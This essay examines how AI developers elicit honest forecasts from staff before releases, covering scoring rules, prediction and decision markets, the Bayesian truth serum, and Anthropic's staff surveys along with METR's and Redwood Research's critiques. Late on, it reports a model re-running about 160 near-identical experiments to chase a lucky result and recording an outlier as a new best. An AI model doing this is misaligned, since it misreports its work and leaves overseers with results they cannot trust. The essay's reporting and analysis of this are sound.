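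NASA had a stronger version in its software department, which Feynman praised as of the highest quality. A separate group tested the shuttle's programs as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. The testers' job was to find faults, so they had no need to pretend. A developer could give two or three employees the same job for each release, with no bonus for launching on time. These employees should send their objections directly to the executive, since a lone dissenter who must first win over the group will usually fail, as the students who preferred candidate A did.

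## Scoring rules, prediction markets and other rewards for accuracy

A developer could pay staff for accurate forecasts, to give them a reason to set aside what they hope will happen. This works in theory if the payment is all they stand to gain. But employees with shares also gain or lose from the decision their forecasts inform, usually by far more than any forecasting bonus.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

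Suppose an employee believes that an event has probability p and reports r. On one yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The employee therefore expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the employee does best by reporting p.

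A simpler rule would penalize people by the distance between their reported probability, r, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance would then expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 0. Staff would therefore do best to round every probability to 0% or 100%.

Under the Brier score, employees lose little by reporting a probability slightly different from the one they believe. If the company pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for each question, an employee whose report is 10 percentage points away from their real belief loses $10 on average, while one who is a single point away loses 10 cents.

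### Adding a gain from the release

Take a question that someone can judge whatever the company decides, such as "Will the outside tester get round the safeguards within 90 days?" The product manager in the invented company believes 30%. Besides the forecasting bonus, the product manager gains B dollars if the model launches on time. Suppose the chance that the executive launches on time is 1 − r, so a higher forecast makes a launch less likely. The product manager's expected total is

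1,000 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + B(1 − r)

Its slope with respect to r is −2,000(r − p) − B. Setting this to zero gives the most profitable report:

r = p − B / 2,000

The product manager's best report is 25% if the launch is worth $100 to them, 10% if it is worth $400, and 0% if it is worth $600 or more. In the previous section, an employee with $3 million in shares lost $150,000 from a month's delay. That employee's most profitable report is 0% even if they are certain that the tester will succeed. For an employee who wants a delay, B is negative and the best report is higher than their true estimate.

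Using bigger bonuses to solve this is unrealistic. To limit the distortion to one percentage point when $150,000 is at stake, the company would have to multiply the score by $7.5 million instead of $1,000. If the executive averages eight reports, each has an eighth of the influence, so the multiplier falls, but it is still $937,500 per person for a single question.

With a fixed cut-off, even a small stake in the launch is enough to distort a forecast. If the executive launches whenever the forecast is below 20%, the product manager can report 19%, lose about $12 of expected bonus and secure the launch. Setting the cut-off in advance still helps because the executive can't move it later, so it makes sense to keep it and take the forecast from people with no stake in the launch.

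Few employees would work any of this out, but a $10 penalty also gives them little reason to look for unwelcome evidence.

### How company prediction markets work

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

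A company may have too few traders for buyers to find sellers, so many firms use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed the usual formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Someone who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ receives

b × ln(p₁ / p₀) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it does not

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative result is a loss. Suppose the engineer who believes 40% finds the price at 10%, and b is 100 tokens. Moving the price to 40% earns 139 tokens if the event happens and loses 41 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 31. Moving it anywhere else has a lower expected gain. The market is therefore a proper scoring rule that traders take turns to use, each earning a reward for improving on the previous price. It has the same weakness as the Brier score when a trader also gains from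 the decision.

### Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence on how prediction markets perform inside companies comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which covers Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Koch appears as "Firm X" in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015). Cowgill helped create Google's markets as an employee and later received research funding from the company.

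| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic data, prices, politics |
| Reward | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
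| Squared error compared with experts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8–9% lower |

Google turned each trader's winnings into raffle tickets instead of giving the prize to whoever finished first. A single top prize encourages long shots, because wild bets are more likely than sensible ones to put a trader in first place.

Ford's market was compared with the official sales forecast, which most traders couldn't see. The comparison covers only six car models over 13 weeks, so the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The results at Google and Koch are statistically much stronger, but the comparison is weaker. The "expert forecast" there came from whoever set up the question, for example a product manager who divided the possible numbers of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges. That person may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster. The traders also saw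 the ranges, so they started from the expert's view and only had to improve on it.

Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic. Contracts on the best outcome for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Almost all of this came from questions about whether projects would finish on time, where the overpricing was about 24 points. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and were too pessimistic about outside news. An AI developer should therefore be most suspicious of its staff's forecasts about its own deadlines. Traders in Ford's feature markets also overpriced success, but they could express optimism only by buying, so it is hard to tell their optimism from a general preference for buying.

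The optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. After a 2% rise, about a typical daily movement, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 points more than usual. The effect was gone a day later. If good news about the company had caused both increases, the higher contract prices should have lasted, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to swings in mood. An organiser can guard against this by collecting forecasts on several days.

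People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. New employees were also more optimistic. Programmers and staff at the two largest offices tended to bet against the optimists and earned more. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. A group of traders who sit together therefore provides much less information than the same number of independent judges.

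The optimistic bias in Google's markets essentially disappeared over two and a half years, as traders learned from experience and those who lost tended to stop trading. But within a single market, the bias grew as trading went on. A market that opens six weeks before a launch is too short for the slow improvement and might show only the growing bias. Ford's feature markets, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could follow for just 15 days, were the worst calibrated. Features that employees disagreed about traded at middling prices, but the focus groups liked almost none of them.

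Koch's traders showed almost no bias from the start, even without prize money. They were forecasting inflation and commodity prices, which they couldn't influence and which didn't reflect on their own work. That probably explains the lack of bias more than the publicity for good traders does.

### What managers did with the prices

At a company meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company's prediction market had given poor odds of filling a senior job that had been open for six quarters. The executive joked about being "shocked and outraged" that staff had not flattered their bosses with better odds. Management then changed the job's requirements and filled it that quarter.

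Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Managers may prefer not to have a public measure of a project's prospects before it is finished. A falling price can also create inside information. Google ran no markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A listed AI developer would have the same difficulty with inside information if it ran a market on its next model.

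### Markets at AI developers

Google's second internal market is the best-documented case at an AI developer. Dan Schwarz, who built it, describes it in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. The market opened in April 2020 under the name Gleangen, and by late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet. That year, Schwarz and the heads of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest with prizes. The questions included whether Google would put a language model into Gmail by spring 2023 and how large Google's next model would be.

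Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's management much more than the staff who worked on language models. Schwarz concluded that the contest's questions should have been about competitors rather than Google. Executives would have wanted to know, for example, whether Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook. Such questions are also easier to ask because a forecast about a competitor doesn't embarrass anyone inside the company.

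Accuracy alone didn't persuade managers either. Those who forecast Google's need for data centres mostly accepted that a market would improve their numbers, but they cared more about having a process that hundreds of people could follow and adjust. At the self-driving car company Waymo, a vice-president told Schwarz that a market on safety measures would help divisions share information, but that the division's goal was to restrict it.

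Anthropic also had an internal market in 2024 and may still have it. Its employee Keri Warr announced it at a forecasting conference that year and said it focused on decision-makers. Anthropic appears to have published no questions, prices or results from it. No AI developer appears to have published scored staff forecasts about one of its own releases, and the informal bets that OpenAI staff made before ChatGPT are no substitute for such forecasts. The case for using markets before an AI release therefore rests on results from markets about other products, such as cars and email.

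Some employees may be betting on outside markets. Four accounts on Polymarket, a public prediction market, together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December, according to The Information. GPT-5.2 came out two days before that date. OpenAI has since dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer who they alleged had made more than $1.2 million from bets on search trends (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). A bet on a release date leaks information and gives the employee a new private gain from the decision, the B in the formula above, so a company that wants honest forecasts has good reason to ban these bets.

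### Forecasts that choose the release

In a decision market, traders forecast what would happen under each option, and the company picks the option with the best forecast. The company can observe the result only for the option it picks, so it cancels all trades on the others. This gives traders a reason to influence the choice even if they own no shares in the company and don't care about the launch.

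Suppose the invented company runs two markets on whether it will go three months without a serious incident, one for general release and one for a partner trial. The price is 60% for general release and 80% for the partner trial. The security specialist knows that the true chances are 75% and 80%. The company pays $1,000 times the improvement in the Brier score.

If the specialist honestly raises general release to 75%, the company still picks the partner trial, cancels the trades on general release and pays nothing. If the specialist raises it to 81%, the company picks general release, and the expected reward is

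1,000 × [(0.75 − 0.60)² − (0.75 − 0.81)²] = $18.90

The exaggerated forecast is still closer to the truth than the old price, so it earns money. It also leads the company to choose the riskier option.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy for a single expert advising a company that always takes the most promising option. They also proved that no scoring rule does this for every trader when several trade in turn.

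Later researchers proposed that the company should sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and divide each reward by the chance of the option it took. Suppose it follows the forecasts 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. An honest specialist now has a 5% chance of a reward multiplied by 20, worth $22.50 on average. A specialist who exaggerates has a 95% chance of a reward divided by 0.95, still worth $18.90 on average, so honesty pays better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a scheme by trading contracts, with the same expected rewards.

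The drawback is that the company must carry out the option it thinks is worse whenever the draw selects it. If the chance of a serious attack is 2% with a partner trial and 20% with general release, a 5% chance of drawing general release raises the overall chance of an attack from 2% to 2.9%. Over 20 releases, there is a 64% chance that the company has to act against the forecasts at least once. No responsible executive would release a dangerous model because of a lottery, and if staff expect the executive to ignore the draw, they lose the incentive to be honest.

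Making the draw rarer reduces the danger but increases the payments. If the chance is one in a thousand, an expected reward of $22.50 requires a payment of $22,500, and a bad forecast can produce an equally large loss. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the organiser's financial risk to a third party, but the public's risk can't be transferred this way.

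A developer could use the draw only between options it considers safe, such as two or four weeks with partners. Ford's feature markets suggest a more useful approach. Employees forecast whether a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest a focus group. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, whatever its market price, so it never had to cancel a trade. An AI developer could likewise ask staff to forecast what an outside tester will find using a fixed set of attacks, and run the test whichever release it chooses. The test wouldn't show how millions of users would behave, but staff couldn't avoid being scored by influencing the release decision.

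### Questions that nobody can settle soon

Some important questions have no answer that arrives in time for a bonus, such as whether a jump marks the start of faster progress. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which scores people without anyone knowing the answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions, and for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

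score for an answer = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Honest answers score better because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An engineer who has seen the model do something remarkable will suspect that a few colleagues have seen it too, and so will expect more "yes" answers than the others predict.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to find the right answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the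 rule correctly picks it.

Over 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In another test, art professionals guessed the prices of modern works. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each person knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. In the same way, AI staff who all know that capability jumps are rare could outvote the few who have noticed one.

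The eight employees of the invented company answer the question "On today's evidence, is this model more likely than not the start of a faster trend?"

| | People | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes" | 3 | 40%, 45%, 50% |
| Answered "no" | 5 | 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 25% |

On average, respondents predicted that 30% would say "yes", but 37.5% did, so "yes" is surprisingly popular although most people said "no". Under the truth serum, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 27.6%, so each "yes" scores ln(0.375 / 0.276) = 0.31, while each "no" scores −0.10.

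With eight people, this result is fragile. If one "yes" voter had said "no", the share would have been 25%, below the predicted 30%, and the rule would have picked "no". Someone who wants "no" to win could also change the result by dishonestly raising a prediction from 20% to 100%, which would lift the average to 40%, so "yes" would no longer be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this, but Prelec's proof that honesty pays is for large groups, and the payments would again be tiny compared with a stake in the launch. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for as few as three people, but it relies heavily on everyone starting from the same beliefs.

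A further problem is that colleagues know one another. After a long discussion, they can predict the vote almost exactly, so no answer is surprisingly popular. If worried employees have kept quiet under peer pressure, everyone underestimates how many are worried, and "dangerous" becomes surprisingly popular even if those employees have no special knowledge. The executive would still want to learn about the silence, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. The rule also can't correct for evidence that misled everybody, such as three test projects that happened to be easy.

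A company would find it hard to learn whether the rule helps. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the rule's advantage over a majority vote was statistically significant in only 40% of studies with 30 people and 50 questions. A release workshop has far fewer of both, and its questions may take years to settle. Lehmann (2024) writes in a review of truth-serum methods that most are hard to test because they are too complex to explain easily to participants.

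Asking for the predictions still takes each employee only a minute, and the organiser can print the predicted shares beside the real ones without using a formula to override the vote. In the example, the executive would see that three people expect a faster trend, although the colleagues who disagree predicted only one or two, and could ask those three what they have seen.

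## Anthropic's staff surveys before model releases

Anthropic surveyed its technical staff before at least five model releases between May 2025 and April 2026, and published a summary of the answers each time. At first the surveys only supplemented tests of AI research skills. Once models saturated those tests, the answers of 16 employees became the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a capability threshold. Because outsiders then examined them closely, the surveys are probably the best-documented case of a developer asking its staff about a model before release.

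| Model | Staff asked | Said it could replace a junior researcher | Typical productivity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | None | Some gain, no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | None | 1.25 times (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None | 2 times (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 2 now and 3 within three months, before follow-up conversations | 2 times (median) |
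| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 now, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About 4 times (geometric mean) |

### The first three surveys

A model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy then required a written case that the company had found and dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

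For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had four researchers spend more than two hours each trying the model on their own work. They took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much more productive the model made them. All four said it could not completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher.

Anthropic repeated the survey with seven researchers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and again nobody answered yes. Six estimated their productivity gains, at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The researcher who reported the largest gain now spent the day mainly managing several AI agents. Four of the seven attributed most of their gain to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, rather than to the difference between the new model and the last one, so the answers about productivity "with the model" also reflected the effect of the tool.

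For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code on its staff. Half reported a gain of at least 100%. The mean was 220%, more than twice the median, so a few people must have reported very large gains. Two said, with caveats, that the model could almost completely replace an entry-level researcher, but neither thought it had reached the threshold.

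### A rule that eight out of eighteen could not trigger

Anthropic applied the same rule to all three models. It would consider the threshold ruled out if the median productivity estimate was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher's job. It warned that the rule would probably change.

Writing down a rule was a good idea, but this one was lax. Opus 4.5 would still have passed that half of the rule if eight of the 18 people asked had said it could do a junior researcher's job. Ryan Greenblatt objected that even a quarter of employees saying so would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that they were right. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but said his confidence rested heavily on outside tests and on assuming that the model was not a big departure from earlier ones.

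Whether a quarter is strong evidence depends on how often staff say yes about a model that can't do the job. Suppose that 40% of staff would say yes about a model that can, and that the executive begins with a 10% chance that this one can. If only 5% of staff would wrongly say yes, four such answers among 16 raise the chance to 65%. If 20% would, the same four answers lower it to 5%. (The calculation treats the answers as independent. Shared errors would make the answers less informative in both cases.)

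All 29 answers through Opus 4.5 were no, which suggested that wrong yes answers were rare. Greenblatt's objection was therefore sound at the time, but the next survey made the rate of wrong yes answers much harder to judge.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic changed the survey for Opus 4.6 in three ways. It set no rule in advance, saying only that if a model had reached the threshold, it would expect many yes answers across most or all of its technical teams. It also surveyed people other than heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. The 16 participants included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Finally, it asked whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if engineers improved the software and tools around it.

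Eleven people said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of these five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting very small gains from using it. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

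Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, even with near-future improvements. In the same passage, it wrote that some respondents felt the model might already be close to that level with powerful enough software around it. Readers can reconcile the two statements only by guessing how much improvement each respondent had in mind.

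The total was also wrong. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In the correct count, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a conversation, and one other gave no answer.

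Other parts of the survey were more informative. Participants said the model lacked taste, missed the consequences of changes that no test covered, and had trouble revising its plans. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and some had seen it finish a week-long task in under a day with a little help. Nobody thought Opus 4.6 was a bigger step forward than Opus 4.5 had been. Asking for this comparison was probably one of the survey's best questions, because it was about models people had used, not an imagined one with better tools. The answer is also consistent with Anthropic's capability index, on which Opus 4.6 lies close to the earlier trend.

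Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model," but it had limited how much depended on that case. After Opus 4.5, it had promised that for every more capable model it would write the kind of risk report the threshold would require, and it already had the required security in place. Most of the safeguards would therefore have remained even if the survey result had been wrong. A developer with an uncertain staff survey can learn more from this precaution than from Anthropic's survey.

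### METR's review

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-ups. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which limits the review's independence, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

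METR rated a problem significant if it added meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and minor if it was very unlikely to change the conclusion.

| Problem with the survey | METR's rating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as under 50% | Significant | Add an option under 1%, or let people give any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | Also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research |
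| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | None needed once Anthropic corrects its summary |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and say what access each had to the model and for how long |

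The survey's biggest flaw was its answer options. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box. If all 15 had believed 45%, which is not a very low risk, Anthropic would have published the same result. Because the question had a deadline in early May, Anthropic could also have asked for percentages and scored them afterwards. If the model had not become a replacement by then, the first employee's Brier score would be 0.0001 and the second's 0.2025.

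METR doubted people's judgement because developers in its own trials had misjudged how much AI sped them up. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate what a model they had barely used could do with better software, as the three-month question required them to do.

METR had no objection to telling staff what the survey was for, but thought its wording could push them towards lower answers. The title named the safety level that the threshold would trigger, and the first line described staff's answers as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff who own shares already have a reason to give lower answers.

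METR worried that employees might feel pressured in the follow-up conversations, and found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. It probably underrated another problem, which is that contacting only the employees who answered yes biases the result even if every conversation is neutral. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think the model could replace a junior researcher, and that one person in four misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, one of the four believers answers no and three of the other twelve answer yes, which makes six yes answers. The follow-ups correct the three mistaken yes answers, but nobody contacts the believer who answered no by mistake, so the final count is three. If the organiser had spoken to all 16, it would have been four.

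Anthropic could contact the five because it knew who had written each answer. Contacting them also creates a longer-term problem, because employees who learn that a high answer brings a message from the organisers have a small reason to tick "unlikely" next time. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure in such a survey, although he did not expect the model to be dangerous.

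METR also criticised the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. It argued that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could speed up AI progress enormously without completely replacing anyone. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automated research in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

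Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the Risk Report. Part of its evidence came from months of public use, so whoever approved the release in February could not have had it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

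Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it held no such conversations this time, so its suspicion adds little. Publishing the original answers was still better than correcting only those on one side.

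Five of 18 is 28%, just over the quarter that Greenblatt mentioned. It is also slightly below the 31% who initially said yes about Opus 4.6, despite the capability jump between the two models. Either the replacement question wasn't sensitive to the jump, or the sample was too small to show it. If 40% of all technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 18 would include five or fewer yes answers about one time in five.

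Technical staff estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI (geometric mean), up from 2 times for Opus 4.6 (median). Under the 2025 rule, which Anthropic had stopped using one model before Mythos Preview, a median of 3 times or more would have prevented it from ruling out the threshold. A geometric mean of 4 usually comes with a median near 4, so Anthropic probably could not have ruled out the threshold for Mythos Preview under that rule.

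Failing the rule would have forced Anthropic to explain why 4 times was acceptable. It wouldn't have shown that the model could replace a researcher, and Anthropic had said from the start that the rule might change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argues that developers should honour such limits even when they think a particular breach shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release will find reasons to make exceptions.

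The threshold had changed by then. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The survey question was still whether a model could replace entry-level staff. A clear no would also rule out replacing senior staff, but a yes would leave that largely open, and neither would be strong evidence about the pace of progress.

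Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time and relied mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression from daily use. It supported that impression with examples of the model's failures. In one, an employee caught four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, despite having twice asked for the facts to be checked. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments at the end of a task, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

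Readers can judge such examples for themselves, which they can't do with "5 of 18". But Anthropic found them by searching through reports of problems, so the examples show how the model fails but not how often. A random sample of 20 tasks from one week, each with a researcher's verdict, would have shown both.

### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

Anthropic argued that even if its staff were four times as productive, its AI progress had not yet doubled. New ideas need large experiments as well as people, and AI assistance does not supply the computing power to run them. Anthropic combined the staff figure with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. It said that doubling progress through productivity alone would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the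 one it observed.

That last claim makes it possible to work out roughly what Anthropic was assuming. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, and output has to rise 40-fold to double progress, the power is about 0.19:

40^0.19 ≈ 2

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On that assumption, a fourfold gain in output makes progress only about 30% faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the staff figure and the calculation. Redwood Research is the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works. The title's "4x" could mean several things:

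- Anthropic would do equally well if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, but had no AI.
- It would do equally well with four times as many people and no AI.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

Quadrupling the number of people speeds up research much less than having the same people work four times as fast, because some research steps must be done in order. The third meaning also overstates the gain, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for the first meaning was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If it came to believe the figure was 4 times, it would shorten its median forecast for AI that can automate coding from about four years to 1.3.

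It also gave its own formula for the pace of research:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a labour speed-up of 4 times makes research about 2.15 times faster. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to such research and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times faster:

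2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

It considered powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Power on labour | Progress if labour is 1.55 times faster | Progress if labour is 4 times faster | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

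None of these powers gives Anthropic's figure of 40 times. With the highest power, a true labour speed-up of 4 times would already have crossed the doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic was either using a model of AI progress very different from the public ones or treating the staff figure as a loose impression. It suggested that Anthropic should publish the model or show it to outside reviewers in the first case, and say so in the second.

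Anthropic and Redwood Research nevertheless both concluded that progress had not doubled. Anthropic could accept the staff figure because it thought progress depended only weakly on researchers' output. Redwood Research thought progress depended strongly on that output, but did not believe the figure. This disagreement didn't affect the conclusion in April, but it would matter once staff reported a larger gain.

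In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff estimated the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. That month, METR found that the capability index was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. For a 12-fold gain, the exponent implied by Anthropic's claim predicts a factor of 1.6, and Redwood Research's central formula predicts 2.9.

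Anthropic's calculation looks better on this comparison, but staff may instead have overstated the labour speed-up about threefold. Redwood Research's formula also gives 1.7 times if the true speed-up was a little under 4. The comparison is rough because the index covers a whole year, while the 12-fold figure describes only the strongest model at the end of it. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the speed-up in a way that doesn't depend on what staff believe.

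Anthropic's case had two other weak points. It argued that even if AI had caused the jump in Mythos Preview's scores, the responsible models would be the older ones that helped to build it. Redwood Research replied that this was backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic also checked several early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than it had first seemed. It acknowledged that it had checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed or credited to the model.

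### Later models in 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports a larger internal poll, which Anthropic published in June. The median respondent among 130 research staff said AI let them produce roughly four times as much. This is close to the April figure, so the earlier result probably didn't depend on who happened to answer, though both groups may share the same error. Anthropic had already run a poll of this size in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, half a year before it relied on 16 people for Opus 4.6.

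For Mythos 5, also in June, Anthropic (2026) based its conclusion on two findings. First, after extensive internal use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Second, its score on the capability index was not far enough above the old trend to suggest that AI was doubling the pace of progress. The first finding still depends on employees' opinions, but it is an overall judgement, without a count of how many employees agreed.

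Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report went further than the April card. According to Webull, Anthropic now judged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet doubling its pace. It was less confident in this view than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

The report also addressed the replacement question with a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Test scores are easier to compare across models than survey answers, but this test ranks Mythos 5 below Mythos Preview, while the capability index ranks it above. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on the test, which could support calling it a jump, but by only 1.5 points on the index, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress.

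Staff reported gains of about 2x for Opus 4.6, 4x for Mythos Preview, 6x for Mythos 5 and 12x for the best model in October. These estimates were rising before Anthropic accepted, in November, that the trend had become steeper. The October polls were less rigorous than the earlier surveys. The polls also used different groups and probably different wording, so the estimates may have been right by luck. The result is still a reason to keep surveying staff carefully.

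### Doing the survey properly

Anthropic got several things right. Participants in the early surveys spent over two hours on their own real tasks before answering, which is more preparation than most expert panels get. They also kept notes, so they had evidence for their estimates. Anthropic also published the split of first answers for Opus 4.6, and outsiders could not have criticised the follow-ups without it.

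Choosing participants is a harder problem. METR wanted a larger sample, while Redwood Research preferred employees who understand exactly what a "4 times" gain means and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not typical. Anthropic switched from heavy users to a mixed group between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the median productivity estimate stayed at 2 times. It is impossible to tell whether Opus 4.6 helped no more than Opus 4.5 or helped more but was rated by less enthusiastic staff. Surveying both groups each time and reporting their answers separately would solve this, as would keeping a core of the same 15 or 20 people from one release to the next.

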